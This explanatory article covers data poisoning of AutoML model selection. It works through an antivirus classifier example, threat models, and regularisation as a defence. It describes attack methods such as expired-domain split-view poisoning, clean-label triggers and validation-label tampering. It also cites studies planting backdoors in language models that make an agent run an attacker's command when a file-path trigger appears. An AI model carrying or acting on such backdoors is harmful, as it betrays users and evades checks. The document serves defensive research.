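# Data poisoning and adversarial manipulation of AutoML and automated model selection

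## How automated model selection works and where data enters it

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software chooses the preprocessing, model type, settings and sometimes the architecture for a given dataset. The user supplies a table of examples with the right answer in one column, chooses a measure of success such as accuracy, and limits the computing time. The software then trains and scores many complete model configurations, called candidates, and returns the highest-scoring one or a combination of several good ones. The search space is the set of all candidates the software may try.

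The data determine nearly all of these choices, so anyone who can alter the data can influence them. For example, a hypothetical antivirus company wants a classifier to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. It has 20,000 labelled files, half of them malicious, and outsiders submitted many of the files. The company uses 16,000 files for training and 2,000 as a validation set, which the software uses to score candidates and pick the best one. It keeps the last 2,000 for a final test.

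Such a supply of files is common in malware detection. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers can submit program files to threat intelligence platforms, where antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. AutoML is also used on malware. *Interpretable by Design* (Assolin, Feitosa and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates the whole process for Android apps.

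### A run from raw files to final test

The software begins the run by cleaning the data and building features. Each file becomes a row, and each measurable property, such as its size or the system functions it calls, becomes a column, or feature. The software fills in missing values, rescales numbers, turns categories into codes and may combine columns into new ones.

This stage alone can decide the outcome. In *AutoML in Cybersecurity*, Saad, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran eight tools on public security datasets, with no attack involved. On one ransomware dataset, the open-source tool AutoGluon reached 100% accuracy, while no other tool exceeded 79%. AutoGluon had converted a timestamp column into a number that almost revealed the correct label. When the researchers removed the column, accuracy fell to 86.94% and a weighted ensemble replaced the random forest as the winning model.

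Next the software proposes candidate models. One might be a set of decision trees with a maximum depth of six, another a linear model with strong regularisation. Depth and regularisation strength are hyperparameters, settings that stay fixed during training. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe the loop of their own small tool, Orcetra. It fits a fixed pool of standard models as a baseline, then tries five families of tree models in turn. After that, early scores influence later proposals, because Orcetra mostly refines whichever family is ahead, with a probability that climbs to 75%, and otherwise picks a family at random.

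The software trains each candidate on the 16,000 training files and scores it on the 2,000 validation files. Each validation file accounts for 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, so a lead of 0.2 points is a difference of four files. The software drops weak candidates, some before they finish training. Many tools then combine the best few in an ensemble, a group of models that vote or average their predictions. Orcetra takes three good models of different types and weights them by their scores, so the scoring data affects the blend as well as the ranking.

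Finally, the company scores the finished model on the 2,000 test files. It does this only once, because choosing among models by their test scores biases the result. Zhang and Zhao made this mistake with their tool Orcetra, which scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result. Orcetra also overran its time limit. On the datasets they later re-ran with a corrected procedure, its share of wins against two established tools fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Selection on the test data explained only 4.8 points of that fall, and unequal computing time explained most of the rest. The bias in accuracy from selecting on the test data reached only 0.27 points, which is still enough to change the winner when two tools score closely.

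### The selection problem as a formula

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, defined the task as combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH:

$$
A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)
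$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of available algorithms, $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of hyperparameter settings that algorithm $A^{(j)}$ accepts, and $k$ is the number of ways the software splits the data. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the share of validation rows that a candidate gets wrong after training on the training rows from the same split. The software chooses the algorithm and setting with the lowest average validation loss. The company has one fixed split, so $k = 1$.

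The formula contains two optimisations, one inside the other. To compute $\mathcal{L}$ for even one candidate, the software must first train it, which usually means finding the internal parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a network, the split points of a tree) that fit the training data best:

$$
\hat{\theta}(A, \lambda) \in \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \ell\left(\theta;\, A, \lambda, D_{\text{train}}\right)
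$$

The inner problem fits models to the training data $D_{\text{train}}$, and the outer problem then compares the fitted models by their error on the validation data $D_{\text{valid}}$. A change to $D_{\text{train}}$ affects the inner problem directly and the outer problem through the fitted models, whereas a change to $D_{\text{valid}}$ affects only the outer problem. Differentiable architecture search, a method for designing neural networks, makes this division less clear by alternating small steps on the two problems.

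Thornton and colleagues treated the choice of algorithm as a hyperparameter at the top of a tree, with each algorithm's own settings on the branches below. Their tool searched 39 classification algorithms this way, along with feature selection methods. That space is too large to try every combination, so practical tools differ mainly in how they estimate the loss and choose which combination to try next.

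### Estimating the loss and spending the budget

The company uses hold-out validation, which sets some rows aside, trains each candidate once on the rest, and scores it on the rows set aside. If the company splits its files at random, an outsider who submits 100 files can expect about 80 to land in training, 10 in validation and 10 in the final test. A random split can also put near-copies of one program on both sides, which inflates the scores of candidates that memorise. The release notes for AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* describe an option that keeps each group of related rows on one side of every internal split, or validates only on rows later than the training rows.

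In k-fold cross-validation, the software splits the data into $k$ equal parts, trains on all but one, and scores the model on the part left out. It repeats this until each part has been left out once, then averages the scores. With five folds, the company would pool its 18,000 training and validation files and split them into parts of 3,600. The estimate is steadier and based on more files, but requires five times as much training. Every file is used four times for training and once for validation, so a malicious submission is certain to be used for both.

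Bayesian optimisation uses past scores to choose the next candidate. The software fits a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, that estimates the error of each untried candidate and how uncertain that estimate is. It then picks the candidate with the greatest expected improvement, meaning the average value of $\max\{c_{\min} - c(\lambda),\, 0\}$ under the surrogate's predictions, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest error so far and $c(\lambda)$ is the unknown error of the new candidate. It trains and scores that candidate, updates the surrogate and repeats. Distorted scores can therefore send the search to the wrong region as well as misrank the candidates already tested. SMAC, one of the two optimisers that Thornton and colleagues used, has a partial safeguard because it picks every second candidate at random in case the surrogate is misleading. It can also drop a poor candidate after a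 single fold.

Successive halving saves time by training most candidates on only a small part of the data. The company could start 64 candidates on 250 training files each, keep the better 32 and give them 500 files, keep 16 and give them 1,000, and so on until one candidate trains on all 16,000. Each of the seven rounds uses 16,000 file-readings, for a total of 112,000, compared with just over a million for training all 64 candidates in full. The drawback is that a candidate eliminated early, because it learns slowly or because a few bad rows happened to hurt it in the first round, is never reconsidered.

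### Tools in current use

Zhang and Zhao summarise how five of the best-known tools search. *Testing the Robustness of AutoML Systems* (Halvari, Nurminen and Mikkonen, 2020) describes AutoKeras, which builds neural networks.

| Tool | How it searches and combines |
|---|---|
| AutoGluon | Fits a fixed portfolio of strong models, then stacks and blends them |
| FLAML | Searches a small set of boosted-tree and linear models, cheap settings first |
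| auto-sklearn | Solves the CASH problem with a head start from earlier datasets, then selects an ensemble |
| TPOT | Evolves whole pipelines by genetic programming |
| H2O AutoML | Trains several model families and stacks them |
| AutoKeras | Searches network layouts and settings with Bayesian optimisation |

Stacking means training a further model on the predictions of the first ones. Data also enters auto-sklearn in a less obvious way, through the configurations it starts from. *A Survey of Open Source Automation Tools for Data Science Predictions* (2022) explains that one version starts its Bayesian optimisation from a ready-made portfolio of configurations. Results on other people's datasets therefore influence which candidates it tries first.

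Most of these tools still appear in recent work. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) uses AutoGluon, auto-sklearn and H2O as mature systems for comparison. Saad and colleagues tested AutoGluon, FLAML, TPOT, H2O and AutoKeras along with PyCaret, MLJAR and Auto-ViML, but left out auto-sklearn because of compatibility problems. AutoGluon's package page lists version 1.6.3 and describes Amazon SageMaker Autopilot, a cloud service, as a managed form of AutoGluon.

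*Pre-Hoc Predictions in AutoML* (2025) gives an example of a search space with eleven AutoGluon models: three kinds of boosted trees, two other tree ensembles, two neural networks, two transformers, a linear model and a nearest-neighbour model. One of the transformers, TabPFN, is among a growing number of pretrained tabular models, which their makers train in advance and users apply to new tables. AutoGluon 1.6.0 added several more and included some in its recommended preset for machines with a graphics processor. A run with that preset relies on both the user's own data and weights that someone else trained.

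The choice of AutoML tool affects how accurately malware is detected. Saad and colleagues tested tools on EMBER, a public dataset of Windows program files. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on malicious files and the accuracy on harmless ones, ranged from 87.9% for TPOT to 93.6% for FLAML. Most of the winning models were boosted trees or ensembles.

### Data poisoning and its three aims

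Data poisoning means adding or altering data so that a system learns or chooses what an attacker wants. NIST defines it more narrowly, as an attack on the training stage. The broader definition is more useful for AutoML because data not used for training can still determine which model is selected. NIST and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) both classify the attacks by three aims.

An attacker may try to reduce a model's overall accuracy, which NIST calls availability poisoning. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker labels malicious files as harmless and harmless files as malicious until the classifier raises so many false alarms that the company switches it off. This may require changing a large share of the data, and NIST notes that ordinary performance metrics are usually enough to detect the attack.

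Targeted poisoning aims to cause errors on chosen inputs. A criminal group might want the company's classifier to pass one particular program and not care how it classifies the rest. Overall accuracy barely changes, and NIST calls these attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a certain pattern, called the trigger. If a malware classifier learns to treat an odd but harmless string of bytes as a sign that a file is safe, any malware containing that string gets through, including malware written after the training. NIST cites experiments in which Severi and colleagues planted such backdoors in malware classifiers without changing any labels. The attacks worked against neural networks, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines, which are much the same model families that an AutoML search tries.

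### One set of rows, two effects

In an AutoML run, the same data can affect both what each model learns and which model the software keeps. Poisoning the training data alone can change both, because it does not harm all candidates equally. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 small images and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. When they mislabeled a random 20% of the training images of clothing, logistic regression lost 5.0 points of accuracy and the random forest lost 0.2, so the forest's lead grew from 1.6 points to 6.4.

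The ranking did not change because the forest led from the start. But with the same losses, a linear model that began up to 4.8 points ahead would have ended behind the forest, and a search would have kept the wrong candidate even with a clean validation set.

Halvari and colleagues saw model choices change in real AutoML runs because of random faults in the data, not an attack. Given 15 minutes and clean images of digits, TPOT chained logistic regression, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a repeat run produced the same chain. With noisy training images, it chose only a nearest-neighbour classifier.

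Wrong labels in the validation set also raise the scores of candidate models that repeat the errors, so an attacker who can alter only validation data can still change which model is selected.

Backdoors can pass the selection step in a different way, by leaving accuracy on clean data almost unchanged. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a white square on 5% of their training images of handwritten digits and relabelled them as zero. The random forest then scored 94.80% on clean test images, against 94.75% without the poison. Its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted, was 100%. A search that ranks candidates by accuracy would not reject such a model for its backdoor, and here the random forest would have ranked first of the three models with or without it. The experiment used a visible trigger and a single random seed. The lowest share of poisoned images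 it tested was 5%, which for the antivirus company would mean 800 training files.

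## Deciding who could tamper with the pipeline and what must hold

Whether an outsider could slip 800 poisoned files into the antivirus company's training data depends on who can submit files and how many the company accepts from one source. A threat model records such facts before the run starts. It lists the attackers the company plans for, what each can change, what each needs to know, and which outcomes the company must prevent.

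### The NIST taxonomy

The usual vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy behind the three aims of poisoning described above. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of attack, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models such as a malware classifier, the stages are training and deployment. The goals are to make the system unusable (availability), to make it give wrong answers that suit the attacker (integrity), and to extract information about the data or the model (privacy). The taxonomy's index also has a heading for supply chain attacks.

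The taxonomy names six capabilities:

- Training data control: inserting or modifying training rows.
- Label limit: a restriction, which applies when attackers cannot choose the labels of the rows they supply.
- Testing data control: altering the inputs that a deployed model receives.
- Model control: changing the model's parameters.
- Source code control: changing the learning algorithm, its random number generator or the libraries it uses.
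- Query access: sending inputs to the model and reading its answers.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, meaning full knowledge of the system, to black-box, meaning little or none. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and might know, for example, which features a malware classifier uses but not what kind of model it is.

The six capabilities do not include control of the validation set or the search space. Testing data control refers to inputs after deployment, so it does not cover validation rows. A company could count those rows under training data control, since they also shape the result. But a defence that cleans only the rows used for fitting would then seem to address the whole capability, even though an attacker could still influence which candidate is selected by tampering with the validation rows.

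### Eight access points

The table below fills this gap for the antivirus company, on the assumption that the files come from a threat intelligence platform, outside antivirus engines supply the labels, and the company splits the files at random.

| Access point | Who can reach it | What they need to know | What they gain | Closest NIST capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rows | Anyone who submits files | Which features the classifier reads | Backdoors, chosen errors, a changed ranking | Training data control |
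| Labels | Antivirus vendors; submitters who can fool them | How the engines' verdicts become labels | Malware marked harmless, or the reverse | Training data control without the label limit |
| Validation rows | Anyone who submits files | Where the leading candidates disagree | Influence over which candidate wins | None |
| Test rows | Anyone who submits files | Nothing beyond the attack itself | A final score that hides the damage | None |
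| Search space | Staff; maintainers of the tool's defaults | Which candidates are easiest to attack | A menu without the safer candidates | None, unless the change is in the code |
| Random seeds | Staff who launch runs | How seeds affect splits and scores | The pick of many runs | Source code control |
| Pretrained parts | Publishers and hosts of the weights | Which weights the preset loads | Behaviour planted before the company's data arrive | Model control |
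| Hosted service | The provider; anyone with the company's login | The company's settings | Control of the whole run | Model and source code control |

A person who submits files can affect the training, validation and test sets, because the random split sends about one file in ten to validation and one in ten to test. The final test therefore can't reveal a backdoor. Any test files from the same attacker contain both the trigger and the label the backdoor produces, so the model's predictions on them are counted as correct.

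The submitter does not choose the labels but can still plant a backdoor by inserting the trigger into harmless programs. The antivirus engines correctly label these programs as harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with that label. Vassilev and colleagues note that these clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned rows.

Attackers also don't need to know which model the search will choose, so keeping the choice of AutoML tool secret is a weak defence. *MetaPoison* (2020) tested this on Google Cloud AutoML, a hosted service that hides its training method and architecture from the user. The researchers uploaded an image dataset with 0.5% of it poisoned to make the model misclassify one particular photograph of a bird. They succeeded in more than 15% of attempts and hardly changed the validation accuracy. *CatBack* (2025) applies the same idea to tables. It designs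 a trigger using TabNet, a neural network, and then uses that trigger to poison the training data of XGBoost, a boosted-tree library. With 1% of the rows poisoned, the attack success rate was above 90% in most of the cases tested, across several kinds of model.

An employee, or a thief with an employee's password, could manipulate the search without poisoning any files. They could delete the more robust candidates from the search space, or rerun the search with new seeds until a preferred candidate happened to win by a few files. The provider of a hosted service has the broadest access, because a dishonest provider could return any model it liked.

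### Evidence that outsiders can reach the data

Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and mention attacks on spam filters in 2008. It was less clear whether a stranger with little money could poison the huge datasets collected from the web until Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) demonstrated two ways to do it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

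Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Researchers who call this split-view poisoning calculated that $60 would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. They also bought expired domains from ten datasets and counted over 800 downloads they could have poisoned, though they served no images.

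Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of attempts. The attacker controlled the images but not the captions, like a criminal who can submit a program but cannot choose its label.

The other method, frontrunning, exploits datasets built from scheduled snapshots. Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. Moderators may undo the edit within minutes, but it remains in the snapshot.

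Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for signs of the domain attack and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks the researchers had recommended. These checks use cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. However, three large datasets released later had no hashes.

The antivirus company can prevent split-view poisoning by storing the files themselves or checking their hashes. Attacks that exploit timing are harder to prevent. If the company exports its data on a predictable day, an attacker can submit new malware just before the export, and the antivirus engines may not yet recognise it.

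### Counts and percentages

Researchers usually state the poisoning budget as a rate. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) defines it as $\varepsilon = m/n$, where the attacker poisons $m$ of the $n$ training rows. For backdoors in language models, adding clean data while $m$ stays fixed has turned out mostly not to make the attack harder, even though it lowers the rate.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Some training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up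 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model and found that increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

The number 250 is not a general threshold, though. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that planted hidden tool calls in a language model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met the study's criterion of 90% attack success, even when the 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000 examples. Anthropic also limits the 2025 finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

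Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for a 4-billion-parameter model, then trained it on clean data to carry out command-line tasks. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. For 92.7% of requests containing it, the model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. Before the clean training, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard capability tests, compared with 58.3% without poison, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor.

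Percentages are still the right measure for attacks on overall accuracy. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predicted clean text as the poisoned share grew. The relative loss $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law:

$$
\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}
$$

The constant $C$ and the exponent $a$ depended on model size and training time. If everything varies smoothly, a small poisoned share $\varepsilon$ should shift the model's parameters in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Since the loss curve is flat at its lowest point, the loss should rise only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues explain by heavy tails in the data, where rare examples carry much of the signal. In either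 case, clean data dilutes this damage but protects much less against a backdoor.

### What carries over to small tables

The antivirus company has thousands of rows, not billions of words. With 16,000 training files, 250 poisoned ones would be 1.6% of the data, so the contrast between a sufficient number of poisoned examples and their tiny share of the data mostly disappears. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples, but this explanation does not apply to a random forest, which is not trained in such steps.

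The evidence from tables is more direct for attacks on one chosen row. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested TabICL and TabPFN, two pretrained tabular models that read the labelled rows when they make a prediction. It used 30 public datasets, cut down to at most 2,400 labelled rows per run. The attack replaced one to five of those rows with exact copies of a target row, each with the wrong label. A single copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the true label reversed almost none. The attack barely changed performance on the other rows.

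Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows. The random forest's predictions nearly always flipped. Predictions from CatBoost, a boosted-tree library, flipped about as often as those from the pretrained models, and predictions from logistic regression hardly ever flipped.

The size of the dataset can be irrelevant when poisoning a nearest-neighbour classifier. If the classifier labels a new row by a vote among the five closest rows, three exact copies of the new row with the wrong label win that vote, whether the dataset has 1,000 rows or a million. Only genuine rows identical to the new one can outvote them, and most of Alparslan's target rows that withstood five poisoned copies had genuine duplicates in the data. Logistic regression instead fits a few shared coefficients to all the rows, so one row among thousands has little effect.

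Saad and colleagues found that AutoML tools often favour tree-based models on security data, so a search that selects only for accuracy may pick the kind of model that one or two bad rows can fool.

Alparslan's attack is harder to carry out against the antivirus company because the attacker must know the target's exact features and control the label. A criminal group knows its own malware, but to get a harmless label on the same feature values, it would need the engines to miss the malware or a harmless program that shares those values. Exact copies with conflicting labels are also easy to find. Makers of pretrained tabular models train them mostly on synthetic tables, so buying expired domains would usually achieve nothing. The attacker would have to tamper with the weights or with the process that generates the tables.

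### Setting the budget

The budget should reflect what an attacker can submit. Suppose the company accepts 100 files per account and believes it would notice more than three accounts working together. The budget is then 300 files, or 1.5% of the 20,000. A random split would put about 240 of them in training, 30 in validation and 30 in the final test.

These are averages, and in roughly 2% of random splits more than 40 of the 300 files land in validation, so 40 is a safer number to plan for. If one candidate gets all 40 right and a rival gets all 40 wrong, the gap moves by 2 percentage points, ten times the 0.2-point lead in the earlier example.

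The company should also compare the budget with the smallest group of files it cares about. Vassilev and colleagues describe subpopulation attacks, which need a number of poisoned rows proportional to the size of the targeted group. If only 40 training files belong to one ransomware family, 240 poisoned files outnumber them six to one. Doubling the rest of the dataset would halve the overall percentage of poisoned files but would not change this ratio.

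The company could now write the following threat model. A criminal group can submit 300 files but cannot set their labels. It knows which features the classifier uses, but not which model the AutoML software will select. It wants the classifier to pass any of its future malware that contains a chosen string of bytes. The company trusts its staff, the antivirus engines, the AutoML software and the pretrained weights. Its trust in each of these is an assumption that it should be able to justify.

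### Four meanings of robustness

A claim that a pipeline is robust to 300 poisoned files could mean four things. The company can measure them by rehearsing an attack. It runs the search on files it believes to be clean, adds poisoned files up to the budget, and runs the search again. It then scores both results on a trusted set, a small labelled dataset that outsiders cannot alter.

The strictest requirement is that poisoning doesn't change which candidate the search selects. The company can measure this as the share of poisoned runs that select the same candidate as the clean run. Searches often vary from seed to seed, so the company should also repeat the clean run a few times to see how often the selection changes without an attack.

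Another meaning is that selection regret stays small. Let $f_c$ be candidate $c$ as trained in the poisoned run, $\hat{c}$ the candidate that the search chose, and $a(f)$ the accuracy of model $f$ on clean data. Regret is the accuracy of the best available candidate minus that of the chosen one:

$$
r = \max_{c}\, a(f_c) - a(f_{\hat{c}})
$$

A user of the product will care more about whether the deployed model keeps its accuracy. If $f_0$ is the model from the clean run, the clean accuracy drop is $a(f_0) - a(f_{\hat{c}})$, which splits into two parts:

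$$
a(f_0) - a(f_{\hat{c}}) = \left[a(f_0) - \max_{c}\, a(f_c)\right] + r
$$

The bracketed term is the harm that poisoning did to the training of even the best candidate, and $r$ is the harm from selecting a worse candidate. A large bracketed term suggests that the training data was poisoned, while a large $r$ usually suggests that the validation data was.

Finally, robustness can mean that the model contains no backdoor. The measure is the attack success rate, here the share of malicious files that the model classifies as harmless once they contain the trigger. The company should compare this rate with the share of malicious files that the model misses without the trigger. For a targeted attack, it can apply the same measure to the files the attacker chose.

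Suppose a clean run gives boosted trees 95.0% accuracy, a random forest 94.8% and logistic regression 91.0%. The table shows four hypothetical attacks on this search.

| What the attacker poisons | Winner | Selection regret | Clean accuracy drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few validation labels | Random forest | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 5% |
| Many validation labels | Logistic regression | 4.0 points | 4.0 points | 9% |
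| Labels throughout the training data | Boosted trees | 0 | 7.0 points | 12% |
| Training files, with a trigger | Boosted trees | 0 | 0.1 points | 98% |

With a few false validation labels, the pipeline fails the same-winner test, but the model it picks is almost as good. False labels throughout the training data hurt every candidate, so the search picks the same winner with no regret, but that model is much worse than it would have been with clean data. Under the trigger attack, the pipeline passes the tests for winner, regret and accuracy, but the chosen model misses nearly all malware that contains the trigger. The success rates of 5% to 12% in the other rows reflect only the malware that the models ordinarily miss.

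The trigger row resembles the image experiments by Khan and Abusaqer, in which every backdoor worked at least 96.67% of the time.

The attack success rate matters most for the company's threat model and is the hardest to establish. The company can measure accuracy with clean files alone, but to measure the attack success rate it needs the trigger, which the attacker keeps secret. A low rate in rehearsal therefore rules out only the triggers the company tried.

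## Choosing models and hyperparameters when training data may be poisoned

In the antivirus company's threat model, a criminal group can get about 240 of its 300 files into the training data. A candidate model's hyperparameters largely determine how closely it fits those files. The hyperparameter researchers have studied most is the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting single rows too closely. An AutoML search usually tunes this strength itself, so poisoned rows can change the penalty as well as the model.

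### How a penalty limits what one row can do

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to score a file. Without a penalty, a few odd rows can push some weights to extreme values. L2 regularisation makes extreme weights expensive by adding their squared size to the training loss:

$$
\ell_{\lambda}(\theta; D) = \ell(\theta; D) + \frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2
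$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss on the dataset $D$, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising $\lambda$ by 1 makes the penalty about 2.7 times as strong. L1 regularisation instead adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero.

Calculus shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the attacker slightly changes the features $x$ of one poisoned row. The trained weights $\hat{\theta}$ then move by

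$$
\frac{d\hat{\theta}}{dx} = -\left(H + e^{\lambda} I\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}
$$

The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the ordinary loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A stronger penalty makes the bracketed term larger, so the weights move less. The effect is greatest in directions where the unpoisoned rows constrain the weights only weakly. If the curvature in some direction is 0.1 and the penalty adds 0.9, the same change moves the weights about a tenth as far, other things being equal.

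*Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with one poisoned point in a small two-class dataset. The point swung the boundary between the classes when there was no penalty, but hardly moved it when the penalty was strong. The researchers also worked out the best $\lambda$ for each position of the poisoned point, judged by error on separate clean data. This value was highest where the point could most harm a model trained without a penalty.

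### An attack that allows for re-tuning

A company that tunes $\lambda$ afresh on each new dataset will respond to poison without knowing it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built this response into the attacker's problem:

$$
\min_{\lambda}\; \max_{P}\; \mathcal{L}\left(D_{\text{trust}}, \hat{\theta}\right)
\quad \text{where} \quad
\hat{\theta} \in \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \ell_{\lambda}\left(\theta;\, D_{\text{train}} \cup P\right)
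$$

The attacker chooses the poisoned rows $P$ to maximize the validation loss $\mathcal{L}$, and the defender chooses $\lambda$ to minimize it. Both choices affect the loss through the weights $\hat{\theta}$, which are trained on the honest and poisoned rows together. The validation data $D_{\text{trust}}$ is a small trusted set that the attacker knows but cannot alter. The attacker also knows the training data and the model.

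The defender moves first in the formula, but a real company tunes its hyperparameters after the poisoned data has arrived. The order doesn't matter at a saddle point, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, and the researchers looked for such solutions.

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) extends the work and describes the full procedure. The attack copies some training rows at random, flips their labels and then keeps those labels fixed. It trains the model for a fixed number of steps, then works backwards through them to find how a small change in each poisoned feature, or in $\lambda$, would alter the validation loss. It adjusts the features to raise the loss and $\lambda$ to lower it, keeps both within permitted ranges, and repeats. For logistic regression on images of digits, each batch of 350 poisoned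 images went through 140 rounds. Each image has 784 pixels, so the attack adjusted 274,400 numbers at once, far too many to search by trial and error.

This method can get stuck at a solution that is good but not the best, so a more damaging set of rows may exist. In other respects, the attack is stronger than anything the criminal group could manage, because it can set pixels to any value, while the group has to submit working programs and the antivirus engines decide their labels.

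### Why attacks with a fixed penalty looked worse

Earlier attacks of this type kept the hyperparameters constant however much poison they added. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with re-tuning on three two-class image problems: the digits 0 versus 8, trousers versus pullovers, and aeroplanes versus frogs. Each problem had 5,000 training images, plus a trusted set of 500 images for the first two and 1,000 for the third. The attack replaced up to 1,750 training images, or 35%, in steps of 350. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

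For logistic regression, they tried four ways of setting the penalty:

| Penalty | Error without poison | Error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises a lot |
| Tuned once on clean data, then fixed | Low | Rises a lot |
| Fixed at a very high value | Higher, most of all for aeroplanes and frogs | Rises moderately |
| Re-tuned on the trusted set | Low | Rises moderately |

A regularization penalty tuned on clean data worked well on clean data but gave little protection against poisoning. A very strong penalty protected the model but made it too crude for normal use. Re-tuning the penalty came close to the better of these two results on both clean and poisoned data.

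*Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, describes a neural network trained on 512 images to tell dogs from fish, with 171 trusted images for tuning. With almost no regularisation penalty, the network's error climbed to 12% when 85 of the training images (16.6%) were poisoned. With a re-tuned penalty, the error rose moderately and stopped rising when about 10% of the images were poisoned.

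The tuned regularization penalty rose as the amount of poison increased. In the 2023 experiments, which tested poisoning levels up to 35%, it eventually levelled off, so a stronger penalty can compensate for poisoning only to a point. L1 and L2 regularization gave similar protection.

Regularisation helped neural networks more than it helped logistic regression, probably because an attacker can change the decision boundary of a flexible model more. When each layer of the network had its own penalty, the penalties in the later layers rose fastest, which suggests that the attack mainly affects those layers. But separate penalties gave almost the same error as a single one, so they are hardly worth the extra tuning.

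Experiments with the older attacks therefore measured the harm to a defender who never re-tunes. They generally underestimate how much regularisation helps, but they are still a fair test for a company that picks its settings once and leaves them.

None of these experiments included boosted trees or random forests, which AutoML selects in most runs on security data. Trees have comparable settings, such as the minimum number of files in a leaf, the group of files at the end of a branch that share a prediction. A tree whose leaves must hold at least 50 files can't isolate three poisoned files, but it can isolate 240. It is an open question whether tuning such settings protects trees as well as it protects logistic regression.

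### What happens without a clean set

All this protection depends on tuning with data that the attacker can't alter. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-validation offers no protection, because every split has poisoned data in both its training and validation sets.

This can lead to the choice of a penalty that is too weak. Suppose 30 of the company's 2,000 validation files have false labels, and the training data contains similar files with the same false labels. A candidate with a weak penalty learns the false pattern, while one with a strong penalty does not.

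| | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 1,970 clean files | 1,865 | 1,880 |
| "Correct" on 30 poisoned files | 30 | 0 |
| Score the software sees | 94.75% | 94.00% |
| Accuracy on the clean files | 94.7% | 95.4% |

The software picks the weak penalty, although the strong one is better on clean files. Five-fold cross-validation would not fix this, because it would spread the 270 poisoned files in the company's pool of 18,000 across all five parts. Each part of 3,600 would contain about 54 poisoned files, which is again 1.5%.

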